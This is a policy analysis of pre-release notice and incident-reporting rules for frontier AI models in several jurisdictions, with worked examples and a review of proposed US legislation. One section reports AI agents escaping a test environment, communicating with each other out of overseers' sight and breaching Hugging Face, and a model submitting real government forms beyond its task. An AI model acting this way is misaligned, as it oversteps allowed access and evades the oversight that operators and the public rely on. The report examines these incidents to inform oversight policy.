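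Voluntary access has therefore let Britain test some of the world's most capable models early. But these tests require the cooperation of the developer and, for American models, the US government.

### Where British legislation stands

Britain has no law on the safety of frontier models. The government has held that most AI should be regulated where people use it, through existing laws for each sector. In January 2026, an MP asked what ministers could do to delay or prohibit a release if AISI found that a model could help someone make a weapon of mass destruction. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, named no power to stop the release. He replied that procurement law could keep risky suppliers out of the public sector and that other laws protected against chemical and biological incidents.

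Pressure for legislation grew during the year. Narayan told MPs in July that a law could eventually form part of the government's approach, and Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI bill in September. In October, Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the government was struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address.

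The British government's most concrete step has been to table an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill on 19 October. Commentators disagree about the amendment's reach. The opinion article *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) argues that ministers could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and require them to test their models. Miller's *Cyber security* describes a power to gather information after an incident caused by "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. When an MP asked for an example of what the clause would cover, the minister said he might have to write to her with one.

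Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* summarises the government's stated aim as understanding how AI cyber incidents happen and preventing repeats, which is closer to Miller's narrower reading. Later regulations will fill in the details. On either reading, the power concerns inspection, testing or incidents, and would not require developers to announce each new model before launch.

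Smith also warns that Britain could lose early access to new models if it regulates. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that, compared with the United States, developers delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in Britain and 11 per cent in the EU. Britain has no frontier AI law, so other regulations or commercial decisions must explain its figure. The higher EU figure is consistent with Smith's warning but does not show which EU rules caused the delays.

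**The proposed AI bill.** The most detailed case for new powers is *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published in November by the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. It identifies ten gaps in British safeguards, including no statutory access to models and no power to halt deployment. It concludes that voluntary cooperation cannot guarantee early access, or action when AISI and a company disagree about a model's safety.

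The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, a new regulator could pause high-risk training and delay or prohibit deployment. Developers of designated high-risk systems would have to support their safety claims with evidence and give independent evaluators meaningful access. AISI would give technical advice but would not become the regulator. Keeping the roles separate could help AISI preserve its relationship with developers, who may be less open with a body that can punish them.

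A British statute would still be limited in practice because, as the committee notes, most leading developers have their headquarters in the United States or China, beyond Britain's jurisdiction. Britain could make early access a condition of serving British customers, but a company might respond by launching there late or not at all. If the White House again asked a company to withhold a model, the company would also have to choose between that request and British law.

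On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham acknowledged that the existing approach might not always be enough, according to Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI* (2026). For now he is continuing with voluntary cooperation. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he asks companies to be open about risks and offers independent evaluation by AISI. He also wants the G20 countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's presidency in 2027.

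### South Korea's compute threshold

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It has separate rules for generative AI, for "high-impact" AI in sensitive fields, and for "high-performance" AI, its term for frontier systems. Officials called the safety duties for high-performance AI a world first (Jie, 2026, *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*). The EU's duties for models with systemic risk were already in force, though South Korea may have been the first single country to adopt such duties.

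The Ministry of Science and ICT, which administers the Act, set the threshold for high-performance AI at 10^26 operations of cumulative training compute, according to Cooley's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* (2026). American states use the same figure, which is ten times the EU threshold. The Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* gives it as 10^26 operations per second. That would be a measure of speed, and a million times Biden's reporting threshold for the largest computing clusters, which was 10^20 operations per second.

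Compute may not be South Korea's only test. The Ministry of Science and ICT's draft safety notice added criteria based on risk, according to Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*. A developer may not be able to tell whether a system meets those criteria until it is finished.

*One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the American technology-policy think tank ITIF, criticised compute thresholds as blunt and the Act's reporting duties as too focused on process. It argued for oversight based on how systems perform. As with the EU threshold, the criticism applies more strongly to lasting safety duties than to a simple notice.

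### What developers must report, and when

Article 32 of the Act requires a developer of a high-performance system to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, and to prepare to handle incidents. The developer must then submit the results to the ministry. A government decree and the ministry's notice set out the details.

Some of the safety work will probably have to happen before release, since a system's life cycle includes its development, but reporting that work is a separate duty. The draft notice set time limits for reports, but a report gives the ministry advance warning only if it is due before launch. The ministry might learn of a model months early if the time limit ran from the day the model crossed the threshold, as in the EU, but would learn too late to examine it before launch if the limit ran from release.

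Cooley and Baker Botts describe a duty to report on safety measures, which is different from announcing a planned release. Their description does not rule out a report being due before a launch, so South Korea cannot confidently be counted as having or lacking a pre-notification requirement. The Act does show that a legislature can use compute to decide who owes safety duties without making release the event that triggers a report.

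The rules for high-impact AI apply more directly to the period before launch. According to Cooley, operators must "make efforts" to assess effects on fundamental rights before building such AI into a product or service. This is an assessment by the company, not a notice to the government. Whether AI counts as high-impact depends on where it is used, so a frontier model does not qualify merely because of its size. A system can fall into both categories and be subject to both sets of duties.

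### Fines and foreign developers

The government has postponed the Act's fines but not its duties. In September 2025 it promised a grace period of at least a year, according to The Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives*. *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* (Yoo, 2025) reports that the ministry rejected calls to suspend the duties as well. If the year runs from the day the Act took effect, the earliest fines could come on 22 January 2027. Until then, a developer that fails to submit its results is breaking the law but is unlikely to be fined.

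The Act also reaches companies abroad if their conduct affects the Korean market. The International Trade Administration, a US government agency, lists three thresholds, any one of which may require a foreign AI company to appoint a representative in South Korea:

- total revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about $662 million) in the previous year;
- revenue from AI services of at least 10 billion won (about $6.6 million) in the previous year;
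- an average of at least 1 million daily users in South Korea over the last three months of the year.

A company may also need a representative if the ministry has fined it for ignoring an order to suspend or correct its conduct. The largest American developers will easily meet at least one of the thresholds, but a new laboratory with little revenue and only 200,000 daily Korean users might not. If it had trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, the safety duties could apply while the ministry had no local representative to contact. The thresholds also use the previous year's figures, so a service that became popular in February might operate for most of a year before it had to appoint a representative.

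## One model release followed through each set of rules

The differences between these rules are easiest to see in a single release. Suppose an American company with $2 billion in annual revenue starts training a general-purpose model on 1 January 2028, the day the last of Illinois's main duties takes effect. It uses 3 × 10^26 operations at a steady rate over 90 days. The model passes the EU's threshold of 10^25 on day 3, and the threshold of 10^26 that the American states and South Korea use on day 30. After that:

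- on day 100 (9 April), the company's staff start using the model internally;
- on day 160 (8 June), 20 American partner companies get it;
- on day 180 (28 June), it opens to the public in the United States, the EU, Britain and South Korea, but not in mainland China.

The company has signed the EU's Code of Practice and trains the model in California. Some of the staff who use the model from day 100 work in New York and Illinois. The example assumes that the rules do not change before 2028.

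### What is due, and when

| Rules | What is due, on which day and to whom | What the recipient may do |
|---|---|---|
| US federal review | Nothing compulsory. The company may give the NSA and other agencies access from day 130 to day 160 if the model is covered | Test the model and help choose partners, but not block its release under the order |
| California | Framework online from day 1 and transparency report by day 160, both for the public; internal-use summary to the Office of Emergency Services by day 182 | The attorney general can seek fines |
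| New York | Disclosure statement to the Department of Financial Services by day 100; otherwise the same documents as in California | The attorney general can seek fines, and the department can fine the company for a missing statement |
| Illinois | As in New York, but to the state's emergency management agency, plus a yearly audit | The attorney general can seek fines, and the agency can fine the company for a missing statement |
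| European Union | Compute notice to the Commission by day 15; framework to the AI Office by day 49; model report by day 180, or day 201 with an extension | Demand information, test the model, request changes or a recall, and fine the company up to $60 million |
| China | Nothing, because the service is not open to the mainland public | Have the service blocked if it reaches mainland users anyway |
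| Britain | Nothing compulsory. The company may give AISI access, probably from day 160 to day 180 if American agencies test first | Test the model and advise the company |
| South Korea | Safety results to the Ministry of Science and ICT at some point after day 30 | Order the company to correct its conduct, and fine it |

The company notifies the Commission first, on day 15 if it finishes its compute estimate on the day training starts. If it finished the estimate in early December, the notice would be due before training began. Either way, the Commission has more than five months before the launch, although at first it knows only the approximate amount of compute the company plans to use.

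Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* advises developers to expect that they will have to ask the government whether a model with significant cyber capabilities is covered. If the model in this example is covered and the company offers the full 30 days, federal testers start work 50 days before the public launch.

The states learn very little in advance. Suppose the company sends its internal-use summaries on the last day of each quarter. The 31 March summary (day 91) comes too early to cover internal use that starts on day 100, and the next is due on 30 June, two days after the public launch. With a different reporting cycle, the states could learn of the internal use weeks earlier, but all three laws allow this timing.

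The framework that California requires should be online from day 1, because the state's definition of a frontier developer includes a company that "intends to use" enough compute. The Illinois definition omits those words, so a company could argue that its duties there begin only when training passes 10^26 operations on day 30.

New York must publish a list of the large developers that have filed disclosure statements, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (2026), and the Illinois bill contains the same duty. If this were the company's first frontier model, its name on the list would hint to outsiders that it was building one, but an established developer would already be listed. The day-100 deadline depends on whether staff who use the model in New York or Illinois are "operating" it there, a word neither law defines. On that reading, if the company filed only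 at the public launch, it would be 80 days late and could owe $80,000 in each state.

South Korea's reporting date is the least certain, because the time limit could run either from when the model reaches the threshold or from its release. The company would also need a Korean representative, because its revenue is about three times the level at which South Korea requires one.

To open the service in mainland China on day 180 as well, the company would have needed a completed filing by then. If the tests took three months, it would have had to apply around day 90, when training ended.

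### Whether the partner preview is a deployment

The transparency report is due on day 160 only if giving the model to partners counts as deploying it. In California and New York, access given mainly to develop or evaluate the model does not count (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025; New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*).

Letting a bank use the model to repair its own software counts as deployment, but letting a security firm spend the same 20 days trying to break the model and report what it finds does not. In the second case, the company's report can wait until day 180.

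Most previews mix testing with business use. Each partner is a separate third party, so one partner using the model for its own business is probably enough to bring the date forward, even if the other 19 only test it. The company might reply that it ran the whole preview to collect feedback. The wording gives that argument some support, because it refers to the purpose of making the model available rather than to everything the partner then does with it. The argument would be hard to sustain if partners paid the normal price and built the model into their products.

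The Illinois General Assembly extended the exception to access for "researching" the model. This would cover a university studying how the model deceives its users, but not one using the model to study proteins, because that research is not about the model.

The company has a reason to prefer the later date, because the report must include the model's intended uses and release date, and publishing it on day 160 could give competitors 20 days' warning of the public launch. The maximum fine for a first violation, $1 million in each state, is 0.05 per cent of the company's revenue. A cautious company would still publish on day 160, and the table assumes this one does.

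The federal order counts the 30 days back from release to "other trusted partners", a term that Latham & Watkins notes is undefined. If the 20 partners are ordinary customers whom officials had no part in choosing, day 160 may not be the date to count back from. The order gives no other date, so the company and the agencies would have to agree on one.

The preview makes no difference in the EU as long as all the partners are American. If one partner were in Ireland, the model would probably reach the European market on day 160, and the model report would be due that day. With the full extension of 15 business days, the AI Office could receive the report on day 181, a day after the public launch.

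### Publishing the weights

Suppose the company also publishes the weights on day 180. This removes or tightens none of its American pre-launch duties. The state transparency reports are still due, because publishing weights makes a model available for copying and modification. The federal review is still voluntary, and the order's disclaimer of mandatory licensing expressly covers "publication" as well as release.

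The state rules are much less effective after the launch. Once everyone is authorised to have the weights, unauthorised access to them can no longer count as a critical safety incident. The company must still report the other kinds of incident, but it can't monitor copies running on other people's computers, so it may never learn of an incident involving one.

The people running those copies mostly have no obligations. Davis Wright Tremaine explains that companies that only host or build on others' models are not frontier developers under New York's law. Someone who removes the safeguards with a little fine-tuning probably isn't one either, so nobody would have to publish a report on the altered model. The Illinois definition lacks the other states' reference to compute that "the person has used", which leaves slightly more room to argue that it covers someone who modifies a model.

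The EU still receives its notice by day 15. Few third parties that modify the model would owe a notice of their own, because they would first have to use more than 10^26 operations, a third of the original total.

China's filing rules don't cover the upload itself, so the CAC might first examine the model months later, in another company's chatbot.

### An update after the launch

Suppose the company keeps the weights private but trains the model further. On day 300 (26 October) it releases an update that took another 2 × 10^25 operations, less than 7 per cent of the original total. The update makes the model much better at hacking.

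The company's own framework defines a substantial change, and that definition determines whether the update needs a new transparency report in the three states. The update needs no report if the test is a 10 per cent increase in compute, but a report is due by day 300 if the test is a large rise in a dangerous capability. A company that wants fewer reports can choose the compute test.

The developer could also change its test shortly before the update and publish the change up to 30 days later. DLA Piper (2025) points out that California does not define a "material modification" of a framework.

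The federal order has no provision for updates to a model that is already public. Updates might have moved this model from below the NSA's threshold in June to above it in October, and the company would not have to ask about the change.

Europe does better here, at least when the company has signed the Code. The company doesn't have to send a second compute notice, but if the update undermines the old risk assessment, it must finish a new one before releasing the update. If the company confirmed the updated report on day 300, the AI Office would have it by day 307. A company that had not signed would still have to evaluate the model under the Act, but without those fixed dates.

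China's rules would cover the update only if the company served the mainland public, and even then probably without an amended filing.

### A model that is good at biology but not at hacking

If the model could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking, the federal review would not apply, because only cyber capability triggers it. Only voluntary testing by CAISI would remain.

The state duties still apply because they depend on compute. The company must assess catastrophic risks, including expert-level help with a biological weapon, and summarise the results by day 160. Two exceptions could weaken that summary.

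The laws exclude risks from information that is publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model. This exclusion clearly covers a fact from a textbook. It is less clear whether it covers working instructions that a model assembles from details in 40 published papers, when none of the papers contains the instructions. The company could argue that the information was already public. A state could answer that the combined instructions were not, and that assembling them was the hard part. The state's reading fits "substantially similar form" better, but the company makes the assessment, so it will apply its own reading first.

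The company may also redact its report to protect public safety, and it has good reason to withhold details that would help an attacker. But none of the states routinely receives the unredacted report. In Illinois the auditor may see it, probably months later. If the company had no agreement with CAISI, it could find a serious biological danger, lawfully remove the details from its report and launch the model without any American official having read them.

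The European notice is unaffected because it also depends on compute. The AI Office would receive the model report with only legally classified material removed. If the service opened in China, the filing there would involve testing the finished service's answers to questions.

Fewer of the rules would cover a specialised biological model. The state laws cover only models trained on broad data and designed for general output, so they would not cover a model trained solely on DNA sequences, whatever its size. The EU's notice requirement also applies only to general-purpose models. Biden's order had a separate threshold for such biological models, and no American rule now in force replaces it.

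### A developer with $300 million in revenue

If the company had earned $300 million in 2027 instead of $2 billion, it would not be a large frontier developer, even with the same model. It would not need a safety framework, a disclosure statement, internal-use summaries or an audit, and its transparency report could leave out the risk assessments.

The company would still have to report critical safety incidents and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk. But the penalty sections in California's and New York's laws and the Illinois bill apply only to large developers, so the company would face no specific fine for breaching either duty. An attorney general might try to use other laws, but the frontier AI laws provide little basis for enforcement.

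Even if the model is so popular that the company earns $2 billion in 2028, the company becomes a large developer only on 1 January 2029, about six months after the launch, because the laws use the previous calendar year's revenue. Illinois then gives it another 90 days before it has to arrange an audit.

California's legislature acknowledged this problem in the Act, finding that models from smaller companies "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future and that new legislation might then be needed. From January 2027 the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions. The legislature reasonably wanted to spare companies behind the frontier, but revenue is a poor way to identify them, because a company that can pay for 3 × 10^26 operations of training is hardly behind the frontier.

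The federal review has no revenue threshold, so the company could volunteer, if it could find out how the unpublished process works.

The EU would still require the company to give notice by day 15 and complete every later step. The maximum fine would be €15 million, because 3 per cent of the company's turnover would be less than that. South Korea's safety duties also depend on compute. The company would probably still need a representative there, since the threshold for AI revenue is only about $6.6 million.

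### A Chinese developer with American users

Finally, suppose the developer is a Chinese company with $2 billion in revenue. It trains the model in China on the same timetable and serves American users from its own servers abroad.

The state laws still formally apply, because they define a frontier developer as a "person", with no condition about nationality. New York's law covers models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state, so it would cover this one once the first New York partner or customer got access. It would not cover the company's earlier internal use in China, and the state might not learn of that use until the model was already available in New York.

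Enforcement would be harder. The disclosure statement has to name three contacts, but the listed contents don't include a representative in the United States. The EU and South Korea do require some foreign developers to have a local representative. An attorney general could sue, but would have trouble collecting a fine from a company with no American office or assets. The state could put more pressure on a Chinese company that had business customers or a subsidiary in the United States.

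The federal review probably wouldn't happen. Section 3 doesn't exclude foreign developers, but a Chinese company is unlikely to hand an unreleased model to the NSA, and sources expected the framework to cover only American products. The agencies could test the model once it was on the market. The export controls that Commerce used against Anthropic fit poorly because they govern technology leaving the United States, not a foreign service coming in. The federal powers over foreign communications technology fit better, but they don't require a developer to announce a model.

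China might not receive notice of the release. A company that serves only foreigners does not have to file with the CAC, and the export proposal of October 2026 would not restrict a model offered through an app or API. The EU would receive notice only if the company meant to sell the model there.

A Chinese developer that served only American customers could therefore launch on day 180 without having told any government about the model. If it also wanted European customers, it would be required to give the Commission the same notice by day 15 as an American company would. If it wanted customers in China, it would first have to pass the CAC's review.

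## Models used and tested before release

In the example above, the company's staff used the model for 80 days before the public launch. For the first 60 of those days, no American rule required the company to tell anyone what the model could do. Rules tied to release are based on the assumption that a model can do little harm while only its developer has it. That assumption became weaker in 2026, when models under test broke into other organisations' systems and developers began to rely on unreleased models to build the next ones.

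### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. The models escaped a test environment meant to keep them off the internet, and on 11 July they broke into Hugging Face. A research model that OpenAI used only internally did most of this. When OpenAI (2026) disclosed the incident, it described this model as "pre-release", but a week later it added that it had never intended to release the model to the public. A duty to notify government before release would therefore not have applied to this model, however early the notice was due.

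The main dates come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026):

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 26 May | An agent reached the internet without permission |
| 4–5 July | Agents' activity caused an outage, and OpenAI opened a security incident |
| 8 July | OpenAI rebuilt the affected system, but agents got back online |
| 11 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
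| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered a breach |
| 19 July | A security alert led OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected its agents to the breach |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its involvement |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs or failed to act on them. The first unauthorised internet access came 46 days before the Hugging Face breach. In late May, one OpenAI team noticed such access and also saw agents leaving each other messages, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant this was.

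OpenAI then took nine days to discover that its own agents were responsible. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that it already had. Even a rule requiring immediate notice would not have led to a notice before 20 July if the duty began only when the developer knew what had happened.

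The research groups METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis of the agents' behaviour. OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period leaves out the warning signs in May and the last six days before the alert, so the public depends largely on OpenAI's account of why it reacted so late.

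### Anthropic's tests and the visa applications

After the summer's breach of three outside organisations, Anthropic disclosed several more incidents in October, one of which involved the US State Department.

The model in that case was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the department's website and submitted that instead, according to Hoefer (2026) in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. It filed one visa application in May and 19 in August. Anthropic told the department on 8 October, according to Aydogan (2026) in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*. The department had processed none of the applications and found that its systems had not been compromised.

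The harm was small, but the government learned of the May application more than four months late and of the August ones more than five weeks late. Aydogan does not report when Anthropic discovered them. If the company found them only in October, a shorter reporting deadline would have made no difference, but better monitoring would have helped.

### Which rules required notice

California's SB 53, the only state law in force, probably did not cover the visa applications, which injured nobody. The Hugging Face breach is more likely to have been covered, but it would count as a critical safety incident only if the agents had deceived OpenAI. They got around its controls, which a model can do without deceiving anyone. If the breach did count, the 15-day reporting period would have run from about 20 July to 4 August, ending two weeks after OpenAI had told the public.

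The EU had a stronger claim to a report because GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of a model OpenAI was already releasing, also took part. Its agents copied some private data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. In any case, OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their summer incidents before disclosing them publicly.

No federal rule required notice of any of these incidents. The 30 days of access under Executive Order 14409 come just before a model's release, so they never begin for a model that won't be released. Under Biden's reporting duty, which is no longer in force, OpenAI would have had to report the research model if its training took more than 10^26 operations. The Commerce Department would then have known that the model existed, but not necessarily that its agents were escaping their test environment.

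### Using unreleased models to build their successors

In February 2026, the Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicted that the leading laboratories would automate much of their research and engineering. It forecast that their effective workforces would grow from a few thousand to hundreds of thousands within a couple of years, with AI agents making up nearly all the increase.

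There is evidence of the change, though not on that scale. OpenAI's researchers use agents to write code and run experiments, often several at once, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. People still set the priorities, assess the results and decide whether to develop or deploy a system. These are OpenAI's own statements, and outsiders cannot easily check how closely its staff review the agents' work.

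Officials learn little about this work from a notice at release. Suppose a developer uses one model for six months to write the training code for another, and releases only the second. Officials would learn about the second model, but not how much of the code people had checked or whether the first model had made mistakes that nobody caught. By then the developer might be using the second model to build a third.

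Automation could eventually lead to recursive self-improvement, which Singer, Ziosi and colleagues define as AI fully automating AI research and development, potentially causing an "intelligence explosion". They consider it a new challenge that California will have to respond to. Nobody knows whether automation will get that far or run into limits. Companies hold much of the evidence, so governments have a reason to ask for it before the answer is clear.

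### What quarterly summaries can catch

California sensibly requires quarterly summaries of internal-use risk, since a company can describe the dangers of a model it is using without having a launch date. But the company only has to summarise its own assessments of catastrophic risk. OpenAI could have sent such a summary on 30 June without mentioning the unauthorised internet access, because its leaders had not yet recognised the danger.

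A list of specific facts would leave less to the company's judgement. For example, a state could ask whether any model had reached the internet without permission, which one, and on what date. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, 2026) proposes categories of information that developers could disclose in public system cards or in confidential reports to regulators, and weighs the benefits and limits of each. New York's new office could consider adding such a list by regulation, but in California the legislature would probably have to act.

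### The Americans for Responsible Innovation proposal

The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation has proposed giving the federal government a closer look at how developers use AI to make new models, according to *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, October 2026). The group had set out a detailed scheme in August, in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026).

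The August scheme would cover a developer that had trained, or begun training, a model using at least 10^26 operations and had spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Unlike the states' revenue test, it would probably cover the developer with $300 million in revenue in the earlier example.

The scheme treats internal use as deployment, so its safety standards and government inspections would apply before a launch. Covered developers would also file confidential reports on how far they had automated their research:

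- every quarter, with figures such as the share of computing power devoted to autonomous work and the share of AI output that a person examined;
- within four business days of discovering a material change in automation.

If a company discovered on a Monday that its agents had begun designing and running experiments without supervision, it would have to file a report by that Friday. The scheme is modelled on the reports that listed companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission. It would penalise knowingly false statements, but not a truthful disclosure by itself.

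Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, supports proposals on the same subject from the Institute for Progress, a think tank. In *Import AI 468*, Clark (2026) compares such measures to a car's pedals and sensors, saying they would make it easier to slow down or change course in a crisis.

The automation reports would not necessarily have revealed the problems at OpenAI, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a hacking test, not doing AI research. The group's separate duty to report safety incidents promptly fits that case better. The group's scheme would also let officials act on alarming news, which notice alone does not. The government could order a developer to stop training or using a dangerous model, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless officials asked a court to extend it.

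### The federal plan for reporting incidents

The White House responded to the visa applications within a day. On 9 October its Super Intelligence Force said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and repair any harm, as first reported in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026). The task force called this a national security obligation and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). It specified no penalties, according to Aydogan.

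At its first formal meeting, on 15 October, the task force asked Emil Michael of the Department of War to design the reporting process. Two days later its head, Jay Clayton, explained why it was considering mandatory reporting requirements, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). The task force was still considering these requirements, which suggests that the earlier announcement had not created a binding duty. Such a duty would normally need a statute.

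Michael's process will need a definition of an incident and a starting point for "immediately". For OpenAI, the reporting period could have started with the alert on 19 July or with the discovery the next day. Hugging Face had already detected and stopped the intrusion by then, so a report on either date would have come too late to prevent it. A report about the unauthorised access in May might have prompted questions while there was still time to prevent the intrusion.

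On 16 October, NIST, the NSA and CISA published voluntary guidance on training and testing AI agents that introduces two terms, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. A "control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's limits or oversight. A "near-miss" is an event that stopped short of a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

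OpenAI's late-May events and the visa applications would probably each fit one of these definitions. Neither definition requires anyone to have been hurt, unlike most of California's categories. But the agencies exclude actions caused by an outsider tricking or sabotaging the agent. If Michael adopted the same wording, he would need another rule for hijacked agents, which can do just as much damage.

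### Objections to reporting on unreleased models

**Trade secrets.** A competitor could use figures on computing power and automation to learn where a company was concentrating its research. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes keeping the filings confidential, exempting trade secrets from public-records requests, and requiring public summaries only for safety, evaluation and oversight. This largely addresses the concern about competitors if officials can keep the filings secure.

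Reports sent to government could leak. A government collection of reports on unreleased models would attract foreign spies, and an incident report might describe a software flaw that nobody had fixed. The developer could first report the date, the systems affected and the harm, and withhold the method until the software's maker had fixed the flaw. Keeping everything inside the company is not safe either, since OpenAI's own agents gained administrator access to one of its research clusters during the July incident.

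The Business Roundtable, which represents chief executives of large American companies, complains in its *Response to Request for Information on Regulatory Reform on Artificial Intelligence* that overlapping state AI laws raise compliance costs. That is partly an argument for a single federal report. The burden of reporting near-misses is a more serious problem, because agents under test may often stray outside their instructions. OpenAI found that its agents had used several public web services without compromising them, and separate reports on each would probably have wasted everyone's time. The October guidance recommends scoring incidents by severity, which would let the government ask for immediate reports on serious events and a periodic count of the rest.

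**What counts as internal deployment.** A model changes throughout training, and a company may test dozens of versions that its staff never use for other work. The company could argue that testing a model isn't using it. If that argument were accepted, a rule limited to internal use would not cover the Hugging Face breach. The definition of deployment proposed by Americans for Responsible Innovation does not clearly settle whether testing counts.

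Incident reports can avoid this problem if they depend on what an agent did, as the October guidance does, regardless of whether the company was training, testing or using the model. A routine notice needs a fixed starting date. One option is the first day that staff outside the training team use the model (day 100 in the earlier example). But that would be too late for a model that escaped during a test on day 95, and there would be no such date for a research model that only the training team used.

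## What Congress is considering

Several bills before Congress would make reporting AI incidents mandatory, but most would still let a developer release a new model without first telling a federal agency. The most detailed bill is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced on 23 July 2026.

### Whom the FRONTIER Act would cover

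The bill's text, U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), uses the same threshold as the state laws, more than 10^26 operations, and counts later fine-tuning. Any company that has started training such a model has some basic duties. Heavier duties apply to two tiers of company. To fall into a tier, a company and its affiliates must pass both of its tests over the previous 36 months:

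| Tier | Gross revenue | Spending on AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion |
| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion |

The lower revenue figure would cover companies that the state laws miss. The developer in the earlier example, with $300 million in revenue, would count as large if it had spent $1 billion on AI over three years. The bill would also apply the tests on the first day of each month, whereas the state laws go by the previous calendar year.

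A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the detailed rules and receive the companies' reports. This official could raise the thresholds but not lower them. Raising them makes sense if harmless models come to require 10^26 operations to train. But if better training methods let models gain a dangerous capability with 10^25 operations, only Congress could extend the law to cover them. In the EU, the European Commission can designate such models itself.

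### What officials would learn before a release

Under section 4(d), every frontier developer must publish a transparency report on its website "before, or concurrently with" deploying a new or substantially modified model. The report covers the release date, the intended uses, and any assessments of catastrophic risk and their results. As in the states, officials might not see the report any earlier than the public does.

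The one exception is that a developer deploying a model under confidentiality obligations for security reasons may postpone the public report if it sends the report to the Under Secretary by the time that deployment begins. In the earlier example, 20 partners received the model on day 160 and the public received it on day 180. If the partner preview met the confidentiality condition, the Under Secretary could have the report 20 days before the public launch. The developer could avoid giving this early notice by publishing the report on day 160 or by skipping the preview.

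The bill would also require a developer that redacts a published document to send the Under Secretary the full text. In the example of a model that is good at biology, no American official had to see the redacted details, and this requirement would partly fix that. But the bill sets no deadline, so the full text might arrive after the launch.

Large developers would send summaries of the risks of internal use every three months, unless the Under Secretary agreed to another schedule. They would also register each year, giving their owners, offices and contacts, but would not have to name their models.

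The bill would give all frontier developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. It counts any theft of a model's weights and any "loss of control" as such an incident, even if nobody is hurt, so it is broader than California's law. Under the bill, OpenAI would have found it harder to argue that its agents' unauthorised internet access in May was not reportable, although the bill does not define loss of control.

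**Licensed verification bodies.** Large developers would need a yearly audit of whether they follow their own safety frameworks. Very large developers would also have to hire an independent verification organisation, licensed by the Under Secretary, to judge whether the framework is good enough. The test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The verifier would have access to staff, systems and unredacted records, including records about internal use, and would report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time.

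The government could learn about an unreleased model from these reports, but their timing does not depend on when a model is released. If a verifier reported on 1 March and the company released a model on 1 April, the next regular report might not be due until 1 September. The verifier would have to report within seven days if it concluded that an earlier favourable finding no longer held. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment at any time. The bill does not forbid a release during an assessment or after an unfavourable one, though the Under Secretary's rules could require corrective action.

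### Emergency orders

Section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A verifier that found such a risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours.

The Secretary could first issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days, normally after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. The developer would have 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days to decide. A final order would require written findings and last 90 days, and it could be renewed only on new findings. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and a wilful violation could lead to up to ten years in prison.

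If the Secretary served a provisional order on 1 March and the developer requested a hearing on 11 March, the decision might not come until 10 April. Without a final order, the restriction would lapse by 15 April. Before a final order, courts could hear only constitutional challenges. Anthropic's export order lasted 18 days, so this procedure would not necessarily have restored Fable 5 any sooner. But at the hearing, the Secretary would have had to justify the order, and Anthropic would have received the government's evidence.

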